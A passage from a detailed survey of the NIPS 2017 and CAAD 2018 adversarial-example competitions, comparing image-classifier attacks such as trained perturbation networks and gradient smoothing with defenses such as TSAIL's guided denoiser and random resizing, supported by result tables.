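Team iwiwi, which placed fourth in the untargeted track, trained a neural network in advance to generate a perturbation directly from a photograph, without a series of small steps. The idea resembles the adversarial transformation networks that Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer had proposed earlier in 2017. They had treated the size of the change as another quantity to minimize, whereas iwiwi set a hard limit on it and used a much larger network.

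In *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, Akiba describes four steps in each round of training. The attack network altered an image, an existing classifier labelled the result, and backpropagation through the classifier calculated how to change the altered image to increase the loss. The team then carried this gradient back into the attack network and updated its weights. Over many images, the attack network learned changes that worked in general, instead of solving each image from scratch.

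The team added three refinements:

- It trained against eight public classifiers at once, four of them adversarially trained, so that the perturbations would not depend on a single one.
- It had the network produce a separate perturbation for each of the 13 values of ε. A single output scaled up or down to fit ε would not have let the network adapt the pattern to the budget.
- It gave the network a "gradient hint" along with the photograph, namely the gradient from the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the strongest public defense.

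Training the attack network took 128 graphics cards, but training did not count towards the contest's time limit. The attack took 76 seconds per batch, while the top three took more than 420. Akiba attributes this speed to the attack needing only a forward calculation, though the gradient hint must also have required one backward pass through a classifier. The network was large, and it was fast only compared with attacks that repeatedly ran backpropagation through several classifiers. The organizers' FGSM baseline took just 17 seconds, although Sharma and colleagues describe such networks as faster than even FGSM.

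The images looked different from every other team's. The perturbation flattened fine textures, such as a panda's fur, and added a pattern like the edges of jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers labeled the images "jigsaw puzzle", which is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team had trained the network only to make classifiers wrong, without specifying a wrong class. Training produced a jigsaw pattern that fooled most classifiers on most photographs.

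In a sense, iwiwi had found a targeted attack that transferred, but only for a target that the training process had picked, whereas the organizers picked the targets in the targeted track. Sharma and colleagues later won the untargeted track of CAAD 2018 with the same kind of trained attack network.

### Why targeted attacks barely transferred

Networks trained on the same photographs have roughly the same boundary around an image's correct class, which helps untargeted attacks transfer. The classes beyond that boundary seem to vary much more between networks, so a direction that leads from "cat" to "bus" in one network may lead from "cat" to "dog" in another.

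Dong and colleagues ran the momentum method as a targeted attack with ε = 48, three times the largest budget in the contest. They attacked six of seven networks for 20 iterations and tested the resulting images on the seventh. The method produced the chosen label more than 99% of the time against the attacked group. It did so for 11.4% to 17.6% of the images on held-out networks with ordinary training, and for 0.2% to 0.9% on held-out networks with adversarial training.

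More computing time would not have made TSAIL's targeted attack transfer well. Preparing for CAAD 2018, Sharma and colleagues ran it for 1,000 iterations. It hit the target on 100% of the images for Inception v3 and 96.4% for the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, both of which it attacked directly. On NASNet, an ordinary network it did not attack directly, the rate was 0.52%. It was also only 0.84% against the second-placed 2017 defense, which uses the same Inception ResNet v2 but first applies random resizing and padding, which the attack did not account for.

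Huang's transformations, which had worked well in the untargeted track, sharply reduced targeted success, even against networks the attack had full access to. The networks usually still mislabeled the images, but not with the required label, so Huang left the transformations out of the targeted entry.

TSAIL responded by attacking the public networks behind many defenses. Kurakin and colleagues describe two versions of its entry. For ε below 8, it ran 40 iterations against two networks, Inception v3 with a weight of 1/3 and the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 with a weight of 2/3. For larger ε, it ran 20 iterations against those two networks, weighted 4/11 each, and three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3, weighted 1/11 each. The two versions needed about the same amount of computation, with 80 and 100 gradient computations per image.

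The targeted entry also used a different step from the untargeted one. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, added the result to the running total, rounded the total to a whole number and clipped it to between −2 and 2. A pixel value could therefore stay the same or change by α or 2α in either direction, whereas the sign function nearly always changes every value by the same amount. TSAIL said it used this step to give the attack more perturbations to choose from.

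FatFingers, which had also seen almost no targeted transfer, concluded that it should cover as many known networks as it could. That left the problem of how to combine them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that network $i$ gives to the target label. Averaging the probabilities of $M$ networks gives the loss on the left below, and averaging their losses gives the one on the right:

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_i$$

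By Jensen's inequality, the left side is at most the right side, so reducing the right-hand loss lowers an upper bound on the left-hand loss. FatFingers found that minimizing the right-hand loss hit more targets in the same number of iterations.

Two networks are enough to show why. Suppose one already gives the target label a probability of 90% and the other gives it 0.1%. If the attack doubles the second figure to 0.2%, the left-hand loss falls by only 0.001, while the right-hand loss falls by 0.35. Averaged probabilities give the attack almost no reason to work on the network that still resists. (TSAIL's comparison, in which averaged losses did slightly worse than averaged probabilities, was for untargeted attacks, where the resisting networks are the ones with the flat losses.)

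FatFingers also stopped attacking a network once its loss was small enough, either by checking the loss at each step or by setting the number of iterations for each network in advance. This left more time for the adversarially trained networks, which took far more iterations to fool than the others.

The momentum method is now a weak attack on its own. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks generated on a single ResNet-50 against 12 other models and defenses. The momentum method fooled them 33% of the time on average, compared with 22% for iterated FGSM and 90% for the best newer method. It is now used mainly as a component of other attacks. Several families of attacks in that benchmark use it as their default base, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) improves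 on it and other momentum attacks by adapting their steps.

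## The winning defenses of 2017

The best attackers of 2017 computed their adversarial images using public networks, and the best defenders relied on many of the same networks. The top four defenders also processed each image before a network classified it. TSAIL, the winner, trained a second neural network to remove the perturbation.

### The guided denoiser

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, describe the method. The denoiser receives an altered image $x^{adv}$, predicts the noise $d\hat{x}$ in it and subtracts that noise, and the classifier sees only the result:

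$$\hat{x} = x^{adv} - d\hat{x}$$

The denoiser is a U-net, a network that shrinks its input along one path and enlarges it back to full size along a second. The first path has five blocks of convolutional layers, and each of the last four blocks halves the width and height, so later layers take in larger areas of the picture. Connections between layers of matching size carry fine detail from the first path to the second. A plain denoising autoencoder lacks these connections, so everything has to pass through the small layers in the middle. Placed in front of an ordinary Inception v3, an autoencoder lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 76.7% to 58.3%, while the U-net lowered it only to 75.3%.

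TSAIL first trained the U-net to minimize the pixel difference between the denoised image and the original, $\|\hat{x} - x\|_1$. On images attacked with ε = 16, the U-net cut the average distance to the original from 0.0437 to 0.0164, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. But Inception v3 classified 13.8% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser.

To find out why, the team measured how far a perturbed image $x_p$ had pushed the classifier's internal values at each layer $l$:

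$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for image $x$. On 30 attacked images, the noise left after denoising was small at the pixels and grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, the disturbance was nearly as large as without denoising and much larger than that from random noise. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect.

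The likely reason is that the leftover noise was a fainter copy of the attack. The pixel-level denoiser removed only part of each change. If an attacker had raised a pixel's value by 10, the denoiser might lower it by 5, leaving a change of 5 in the same harmful direction. In a supplement, Liao and colleagues tested this by doubling the noise that the denoiser subtracted. Accuracy at ε = 16 rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, so incomplete removal caused much of the problem, but not all of it.

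TSAIL's solution was to change the loss:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

The training loss is the difference between the classifier's layer $l$ outputs for the original and denoised images, and training adjusts only the denoiser's weights. Fixing pixels that make no difference to the classifier therefore barely reduces the loss, while small errors that the classifier would amplify increase it sharply. The team tried two versions that need no labelled images, one using the last convolutional layer (the "feature guided" version) and one using the logits. A third version used the classifier's ordinary loss on the true label.

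### How it compared with the pixel-level denoiser

The team altered each of 30,000 ImageNet training images with seven attacks, using FGSM and iterated FGSM on three ordinary networks. The table shows accuracy on separate test images. The first two attack columns are for attacks computed on Inception v3, alone or together with two other networks. The next two are for attacks computed on Inception v4, which was not used to make the altered training images.

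| Defense | Unaltered | Inception v3, ε = 4 | Inception v3, ε = 16 | Inception v4, ε = 4 | Inception v4, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-level denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Feature guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Label guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
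| Ensemble adversarial training, no denoiser | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

All the denoisers in the table have the same architecture, so the gain of more than 50 points at ε = 16 comes from the loss function. Training a denoiser also took less computation than ensemble adversarial training. It took at most 30 passes over 210,000 altered images, or about 6 million images in all, while ensemble adversarial training took about 200 passes over 1.2 million images.

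The guided denoiser's output was further from the original image, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image was. The denoiser tended to subtract more than the attacker had added, and it also made other changes that helped the classifier. Those changes helped other networks too. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy at ε = 16 from 38.4% to 71.7%, nearly as much as one trained with the ResNet itself (72.9%). A denoiser trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes also raised accuracy on the other 250, from 15.3% to 65.7%.

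However, the denoiser had been trained on the same attack methods, even when the attacked network was new. The supplement includes a harder test, in which the team attacked five networks together. Against single-step images with ε = 16, the logit guided denoiser reached 70.5% and ensemble adversarial training 50.2%. Against eight-step images, they reached 59.4% and 59.3%. Liao and colleagues describe this test as a win by a large margin, but the denoiser had a clear lead only against the single-step images. Most contest entrants used iterated attacks on several networks, like those that produced the eight-step images.

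### The contest entry

For the contest, TSAIL trained on a broader set of attacks. The team used the feature-guided version and altered 15,000 images in 14 ways, all at ε = 16, which again gave 210,000 training images. It used another 5,000 images for validation. Two of the 14 alterations were harmless: one left the image unchanged, and the other randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 16. Three were single-step attacks on one, two or three networks. The other nine were iterated attacks on seven or eight networks at once. Some of these reduced their step size as they went, and three tried a quick attack first and moved on to longer ones only if at least one network still gave the right answer.

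The entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of them, an Inception v3 and the Inception ResNet v2 that was the contest's best baseline, came from ensemble adversarial training. The other two, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101, were ordinary networks. In the team's tests with two classifiers, giving each its own denoiser worked best. Averaging the output of two denoisers and giving both classifiers the same image lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 67.6% on the attacks involving Inception v3 at ε = 16.

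The training attacks used almost the same eight networks that TSAIL attacked in its own untargeted entry, and most other entrants drew on the same small set. The denoiser's training images were therefore very similar to those in the final, which probably explains much of its 95.3% average score.

### Random resizing and padding

The second-placed team, iyswim, trained nothing. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, reason that because iterated attacks overfit, a slight shift or change of scale may spoil their perturbations. The contest entry handled each image as follows:

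1. It resized the 299 × 299 image to a random size from 310 × 310 to 330 × 330.
2. It placed the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and filled the rest with zeros.
3. It flipped the image left to right half the time.
4. It ran the public Inception ResNet v2 from ensemble adversarial training on the result.
5. It did all this 30 times and averaged the predictions.

An image resized to 330 pixels has one spare pixel in each direction, so it can go in 2 × 2 = 4 positions. At 310 pixels there are 22 × 22 = 484 positions. If the image always stays square, the number of patterns is

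$$\sum_{r=310}^{330}(331-r+1)^2 = 22^2 + 21^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 3{,}794$$

or 7,588 with flips. The paper's own experiments used a wider range of sizes, from 299 to 330, which gives 12,528 patterns without flips.

The team credits the random layers with raising the network's average score from 77.3% to 92.4%, though the entry also benefited from averaging 30 predictions. Xie and colleagues report in their slides that adding random noise, filtering the image or compressing it as a JPEG brought little further improvement.

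Unlike TSAIL, the team tested attackers who knew about the added layers. It used 5,000 images that every network classified correctly when unaltered, and 500 of them for the slowest test. Besides FGSM, it ran two iterated attacks that look for a small L2 change, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. An attacker who knew of the layers could compute the perturbation through one fixed pattern, with the image in the centre of the frame, or through 21 patterns together (five sizes and up to five positions). The table gives the accuracy of the defended networks:

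| What the attacker used | Inception v3, FGSM ε = 10 | Inception v3, Carlini-Wagner | Public robust network, FGSM ε = 10 | Public robust network, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network without the layers | 52.4% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| One pattern | 51.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| 21 patterns | 32.8% | 62.9% | 87.9% | 86.1% |

The high figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack in the first two rows are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can bring it back. Resizing images by a single pixel raised Inception v3's accuracy against DeepFool, another such attack, from 2.6% to 99.4%. Contest attackers could use the whole perturbation budget without penalty, so they had no reason to stop so close to the boundary.

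The bottom row is more worrying for the defense. Attacking 21 of the 12,528 patterns together, less than 0.2% of them, lowered Inception v3's accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack by 34 percentage points. Evidently an attacker needs to cover only enough patterns for the perturbation to work on the rest.

### The team's later attack on its own kind of defense

All five members of iyswim later helped to turn the same idea into an attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resized and padded the image before some of the gradient steps, so that the perturbation would have to survive such changes. They rebuilt the top three defenses of 2017 and followed the contest's procedure, attacking the eight public networks from TSAIL's winning entry. The attack never used the defenses themselves. These are the shares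 of images that each defense got wrong:

| Attack | TSAIL | iyswim | Anil Thomas | iyswim's network without the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 96.4% |
| Momentum method | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 95.4% |
| Iterated FGSM with resizing and padding | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 90.7% |
| Momentum method with resizing and padding | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 92.4% |

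Random resizing and padding layers cut the momentum method's success rate by about 50 percentage points, but only by about 23 points when the attacker used similar layers. Much of iyswim's protection therefore depended on attackers not anticipating them.

TSAIL's defense did much better in this test, which still involved no attack on the denoiser. In the contest, TSAIL's own untargeted attack had also fooled this defense less often than any other.

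The third-placed defense, by Anil Thomas, also relied on changing the image. According to Xie and colleagues, its steps included JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming. Resizing and padding only partly resemble those steps, but adding them to the momentum method raised the method's success rate against this defense from 46.6% to 64.4%. The organizers' report does not describe the fifth-placed defense, from Stanford & Suns.

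### Median filtering

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered as erko, came fourth with the simplest of the described defenses. It passed the image through a median filter and averaged the predictions of four public adversarially trained networks. The filter replaces each pixel's value with the median of the four values in a 2 × 2 window around it. In a window with the values 119, 120, 121 and 136, the 136 has little influence on the result.

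Berdibekov's section of the report by Kurakin and colleagues includes tests with a modified Carlini-Wagner attack at ε = 16. All the percentages are multiples of 1/160, so the tests apparently used 160 images. The table gives the share of images misclassified, without and then with the filter, for attacks computed on three groups of networks:

| Defending network | Seven ordinary networks attacked | Four adversarially trained networks attacked | Nine networks of both kinds attacked |
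|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (ordinary) | 100.0% → 97.5% | 26.3% → 27.5% | 99.4% → 95.6% |
| Inception v4 (ordinary, never attacked) | 80.6% → 75.6% | 21.9% → 22.5% | 62.5% → 57.5% |
| Inception v3 (adversarially trained) | 41.3% → 43.1% | 100.0% → 33.1% | 100.0% → 40.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 (ensemble adversarial training) | 23.8% → 30.6% | 94.4% → 30.6% | 95.0% → 39.4% |
| All four adversarially trained networks | 28.8% → 35.0% | 100.0% → 39.4% | 99.4% → 43.1% |

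The filter helped ordinary networks little, even when the attacker had computed the perturbation on the network being defended. It helped adversarially trained networks a great deal, but only when the attacker had computed the perturbation on those networks. It made them slightly worse when the perturbation came from the seven ordinary networks. Berdibekov concluded that the filter probably does not clean the images at all.

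A better explanation may be that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks are easily disrupted. Tramèr and colleagues found that such perturbations transfer poorly even to undefended networks, so they seem to depend on details of the network that produced them. A slight blur could be enough to make them fail. This was useful in the contest, where the leading attackers targeted adversarially trained networks without knowing about the filter.

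The averaging is harder to justify from these figures. With the filter, Inception ResNet v2 alone made fewer mistakes than the four networks together against every group of attacks, although some of the differences amount to only a few of the 160 images.

### What the teams claimed about informed attackers

None of the four described defenses needed a new robust classifier. TSAIL trained denoisers, and the others changed the image with ready-made operations. This suited the rules, because an attacker could download the classifier but had to guess how the image was processed. In their report, Kurakin and colleagues credit TSAIL with showing that denoising can work against attackers without access to the defense, but note that earlier research had already broken similar defenses when the attacker knew about them.

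Liao and colleagues, the TSAIL team, made the broadest claim, that their denoiser makes a classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. But in their "white-box" tests, the attacker knew the classifier and ignored the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that these "should be called oblivious attacks" by the definition of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, two researchers known for breaking defenses. The team also argued that black-box attacks matter more because attackers seldom have full access to a practical system, which may be true but doesn't support the white-box claim.

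The iyswim team claimed that its defense protected against white-box iterated attacks because an attacker cannot know which pattern it will draw. In its slides, the team considered the contest itself a white-box test because nearly all the top attackers had included its base network, although none of them knew about the layers. In its paper, the team called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" even for an attacker who knew about the layers, and suggested that it might never converge. Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, bypassed the defense by optimizing over the distribution of patterns. Sangxia Huang's second-placed attack in the 2017 contest had already averaged gradients over random transformations, with five seconds per image.

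Berdibekov was more careful, acknowledging in the report that attacking the four networks without the filter is "not exactly a white-box attack" and that median filtering alone cannot stop a strong attack such as Carlini and Wagner's. Berdibekov also noticed that some of the best contest attackers had begun to submit smoothed perturbations, which fooled smoothing defenses on as many as 50% to 60% of images.

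## CAAD 2018: larger perturbations, less time and a stricter score for defenses

CAAD 2018 was the first of these contests in which entrants could download the previous year's best attacks and defenses, test their own programs against them and build on them. The winning attackers did so, but the winning defenders trained a new classifier without using the 2017 defenses.

The online contest opened in May 2018 and offered $100,000 in prizes, according to TechNode. GeekPwn, the organizer, says nearly a hundred teams competed for months.

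### What changed from 2017

Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, list two changes from 2017. The organizers fixed ε at 32, twice the 2017 maximum, and told entrants in advance. An attack could now change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 88 to 152, a range of about a quarter of the scale. Programs also had 1,000 seconds to process 1,000 images on a Tesla P100 graphics card, compared with 500 seconds for 100 images on the slower K80 in 2017.

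The time limit per image fell by 80%, from five seconds to one, but the faster card made up for much of the difference. TSAIL's untargeted attack from 2017 could run seven iterations instead of ten, and its targeted attack could run ten instead of twenty. Attackers therefore lost roughly 30% to 50% of their gradient computations.

Xie and colleagues, who won the defense track, describe a third change, which they call the "all-or-nothing" criterion. A defense earned credit for an image only if it gave the right label under every attack:

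$$\frac{1}{N}\left|\{k : d(a(I_k)) = y_k \text{ for every } a \in A\}\right|$$

Suppose a defense labels 99% of the images correctly under each of 48 attacks, for an average score of 99%. Its all-or-nothing score is also 99% if all the attacks fool it on the same images, but only 52% if each attack fools it on a different 1%.

The two winning teams don't quite agree about the rules. Sharma and colleagues write that the format was otherwise the same as in 2017, which would mean that defenses were scored by an average. GeekPwn's announcements cover the tracks, winners and prizes but contain no scoring formula.

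Only the account from Xie and colleagues fits the scores. All but two defenses scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%. The defense by Sharma and colleagues came third, so it also scored below 10%, yet in the team's own tests it labelled at least 42% of images correctly under each of three attacks, two of them very strong. It could hardly have averaged less than 10% over the 48 attacks in the contest, but it could easily have failed at least once on more than 90% of the images. Sharma and colleagues probably listed only the limits that their programs had to obey. Neither team mentions a change in the scoring of attacks.

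### Results

GeekPwn gives the top five in each track:

| Rank | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | FAIR & JHU |
| 2 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | TSAIL |
| 3 | TSAIL | NorthwestSec | ysharma1126 |
| 4 | NorthwestSec | teaflow | dlight |
| 5 | teaflow | RNG | Kunlin |

The team ysharma1126 consisted of Sharma, Le and Alzantot. FAIR & JHU was a joint team from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University. Its members included Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille, who had entered the random resizing defense in 2017.

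Sources disagree about third place in the untargeted track. Dong, Zhang and Yu claim both second and third place, for submissions under the names Hooin Zira and DLight. Labmem2018 may be another name for Hooin Zira, but GeekPwn lists TSAIL third.

### The live rounds

The capture-the-flag rounds were a faster, smaller version of the targeted contest. LG_Cat, announcing the Las Vegas event on a hacker forum, describes six rounds in which each team received an unfamiliar image and had to make another team's classifier label it as an object the judges chose. The classifiers also had to pass an accuracy test. According to KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018), TSAIL beat five other teams, with NorthwestSec second and YYZZ third.

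In the GeekPwn talk *How to Leverage the Open Source Information*, a member of NorthwestSec explained how the team prepared. Each team could enter only one defense, which had to classify images within a time limit. There was no limit on attacks, so the team chose them for strength alone. The attacks turned out to be so slow that the team had time for only one or two attempts per round.

NorthwestSec had prepared an attack for every public defense it could find. The speaker said the team's white-box attack on TSAIL's 2017 denoiser succeeded about 98% of the time. For its own defense, the team ran two classifiers, one with random padding and one with TSAIL's denoiser, and returned a zero or random label if they disagreed. A random label is good enough against a targeted attack because it almost never matches the target. It would have helped little in the online defense track, where only the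 correct label earned credit.

Six teams and a few rounds are too few to rank defenses by robustness. The talk is more useful as evidence of how much attackers in 2018 had learned from the 2017 code.

### Doubling a trained perturbation

Sharma and colleagues first tried TSAIL's winning untargeted attack. They cut the iterations to seven to finish in time but kept all eight networks, because they thought a large group of networks mattered more for transfer than the number of iterations. The attack came seventh in a development round.

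The team then turned to the kind of attack network that iwiwi had entered in 2017, which the time limit barely affected. Its training had covered budgets only up to ε = 16, and the team simply doubled the result:

$$x^{adv} = x + 2\left(g_{16}(x) - x\right)$$

Here $g_{16}(x)$ is the altered image that the network produces at ε = 16. If the network raises a pixel value from 120 to 132, the attack raises it to 144.

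Sharma and colleagues do not name the team that trained the network, but it was very probably iwiwi, which offered its trained network for download on its code page, *nips17 adversarial attack*. Sharma and colleagues say they lacked the resources to train a similar network for the targeted track.

Doubling the output was crude, since iwiwi had trained a separate output for each budget. But Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a larger perturbation would only help an untargeted attack. They compared the attacks on the 1,000 development images. The two defenses in the last rows are their own: one keeps two bits of each pixel value, and the other deletes random values. The table shows the share of images that each defense got wrong:

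| Classifier or defense | No attack | FGSM on Inception v3 | Momentum method, 8 networks | Doubled attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.1% | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 3.5% | 15.2% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet | 1.9% | 33.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| TSAIL's 2017 defense | 1.7% | 18.6% | 69.9% | 100% |
| iyswim's 2017 defense | 2.9% | 14.6% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
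| Two-bit defense | 10.7% | 26.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| Random dropout defense | 22.2% | 46.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

TSAIL's defense placed first in 2017 with an average of 95.3%, but it misclassified every image when the attack network's budget was doubled to 32. The attack made no queries and used no gradients from the denoisers. The larger budget explains part of the failure, since TSAIL had trained its denoisers on changes of at most 16. But against the momentum method, which had the same budget of 32, the defense still classified about 30% of the images correctly. The rest of the damage came from the attack network's better transfer, and that network had already placed fourth in 2017.

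Sharma and colleagues credit the result to attackers being able to do far more optimization before a contest than during it. The second-placed attack, by Dong, Zhang and Yu, supports this explanation because it also used an attack network, which they trained themselves against ten classifiers.

Their main addition was a training step that put random noise on each altered image before it reached the classifiers, to imitate a preprocessing defense. They also designed a new loss. While a classifier still gives the original label, the loss is that label's lead in probability over the runner-up. Once a wrong label is ahead, the loss is minus that label's lead. They kept the loss from falling below −0.9, so a classifier that was already badly fooled had no further influence on the training.

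In a test at ε = 16, the three researchers trained the network against Inception v3 alone and tried its images on seven other classifiers. The images changed the classifiers' labels 90% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the momentum method. Without the noise, the network's average was 82%, and nearly all of the difference came from the two adversarially trained classifiers. On Ens3, for example, the noise raised the rate from 58% to 83%.

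However, resizing the images greatly weakened the attack. When the researchers enlarged them from 299 to 399 pixels, shrank them to 199 and then restored the original size, its success rate on an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 fell from 93% to 34%. The momentum method's rate fell much less, from 38% to 25%, but was still lower. The trained patterns apparently relied on fine detail that resizing destroyed.

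### Smoothing the gradient in the targeted track

In the targeted track, Sharma and colleagues had to improve the momentum method because no ready-made attack network existed for arbitrary target labels. They wanted their images to produce the chosen label on unfamiliar networks, which the 2017 entrants had almost entirely failed to do.

They first resized and padded the image at random before each gradient computation, an idea they took from the input diversity attack by Xie and colleagues. With enough iterations this worked. The table gives the share of images that received the target label:

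| Iterations | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training (attacked) | NASNet (not attacked) | TSAIL's 2017 defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 16.2% |
| 500 | 82.2% | 50.3% | 43.8% |
| 1,000 | 91.7% | 71.5% | 68.9% |

The time limit allowed only ten iterations. Each random version of the picture gives a somewhat different gradient, and ten are probably too few for the differences to average out. With ten iterations, randomizing the input also made the attack much less successful against the networks it targeted directly. The plain momentum method reached a success rate of 87.4% on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 in ten iterations.

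The team's second idea was to smooth each gradient with a Gaussian filter, which replaces the slope at every pixel with a weighted average of the slopes around it, giving the nearest pixels the most weight. If three neighbouring pixels in a row have slopes of 3, −1 and 2, and the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the smoothed slope in the middle is 0.75. The attack then moves the middle pixel in the same direction as its neighbours instead of the opposite one. As a result, the perturbation contains less fine detail.

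With ten iterations, the results were as follows:

| Method | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training (attacked) | NASNet | TSAIL's 2017 defense | iyswim's 2017 defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum method | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random inputs | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With smoothed gradients | 99.8% | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
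| With both | 98.1% | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Smoothing helped most, raising the success rate on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6% while lowering it only slightly on the attacked networks. Random inputs had almost no effect on their own, but adding them to smoothing raised the NASNet rate to 45.9%. The last column overstates the benefit of random inputs, because they imitate the resizing and padding in iyswim's defense. Against the team's own two-bit and dropout defenses, even the combined method hit the target on no more than 0.15% of images.

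Sharma and colleagues called the effect of smoothing surprising and poorly understood. toshi-k had already smoothed gradients in both attack tracks in 2017. The targeted entry, which came ninth, smoothed them only slightly because smoothing sometimes made the direct attack worse.

NorthwestSec adopted toshi-k's method in 2018 and took third place in the targeted track. A Chinese blog post, *[读论文]CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, summarizes the team's technical report. NorthwestSec thought that adversarially trained networks have uneven gradients with many local minima, where an attack can get stuck, and that smoothing removes these minima.

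A more precise explanation came in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation Invariant Attacks* (2019). An attacker can make a perturbation depend less on one network by optimizing it over many slightly shifted copies of the image. Let $T_u$ shift a picture by $u$ pixels, let $w_u$ be the weight of that copy, and let $\nabla J(x)$ be the gradient at picture $x$. If the gradient stays about the same when the picture moves by a few pixels, then

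$$\sum_u w_u\, T_{-u}\left(\nabla J(T_u(x))\right) \;\approx\; \sum_u w_u\, T_{-u}\left(\nabla J(x)\right) = W * \nabla J(x)$$

The left side needs a separate gradient for every copy, each shifted back into line with the original picture. The right side needs only one gradient and a filter $W$ made up of the weights. A 7 × 7 pixel filter can therefore replace 49 shifted copies with almost no extra computation. On this account, smoothing and random inputs have the same purpose, but only smoothing was fast enough to run in one second per image.

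For the final entry, the team guessed that few defenders would use an ordinary network, so it replaced Inception v3 in the attacked group with another adversarially trained network. All five networks in the group were then public and adversarially trained. The attack randomized the input in only half of the iterations, to recover some of its success against them.

*CAAD 2018: Iterative Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2018) describes the targeted attack that placed fifth. The attack saved time by skipping networks it had already fooled, as FatFingers had done in 2017.

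### Two bits, noise and no jigsaw puzzles

In the defense track, Sharma and colleagues used their advance knowledge of ε. Each pixel value has eight binary digits (bits), and the first two identify its quarter of the scale (0–63, 64–127, 128–191 or 192–255). The team's defense kept only those two bits and passed the coarser image to the five public adversarially trained networks, which the team expected to handle the loss of detail better than ordinary networks.

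Keeping two bits removes only some perturbations of up to 32, although the team reasoned that it would remove all of them. A change from 100 to 120 disappears because both values are in the same quarter. A change from 120 to 130 crosses a boundary, and the defense turns a difference of 10 into one of 64. A change of 32 in the right direction moves any value from 32 to 223 across a boundary. An attacker who knew about the defense could therefore push most pixels into the next quarter, while one who didn't would often push them the wrong way.

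The alternative was the dropout defense, which randomly resized and padded the image, deleted 10% of the values and filled the gaps by smoothing. It then averaged two networks, NASNet and the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. It did better against the team's own untargeted attack but got more than a fifth of unaltered images wrong. The team chose the two-bit version and set about repairing its weakness. These are the accuracies on the development images:

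| Defense | No attack | FGSM on Inception v3 | Momentum method, 8 networks | Doubled attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropout | 77.8% | 53.8% | 39.2% | 33.3% |
| Two bits | 89.3% | 73.3% | 39.6% | 2.0% |
| Two bits and noise | 85.1% | 63.1% | 44.2% | 23.8% |
| Two bits, noise and the jigsaw rule | 85.1% | 63.1% | 44.2% | 42.0% |

The noise was a small random change to the input, meant to disturb the attacker's pattern. It improved accuracy against both strong attacks but reduced it against the weak one and on unaltered images.

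Most classifiers label the attack network's images "jigsaw puzzle", so the jigsaw rule made the defense give its second choice whenever that label was its first. This added 18.2 points against the doubled attack network and changed nothing in the other columns. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, so the development set apparently contained no jigsaw puzzle that the defense had been getting right. With the rule, the defense would misclassify every real photograph of a jigsaw puzzle.

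The rule did not make the classifier harder to fool. The attack still pushed the right answer out of first place, and the defense recovered it only because the team knew which wrong answer to discard. An attacker could make the rule useless by training a similar network to avoid that class. On its code page, ysharma1126 calls the rule a patch against its own untargeted attack, and the team acknowledges in its paper that the gain depended on perfect knowledge of that attack.

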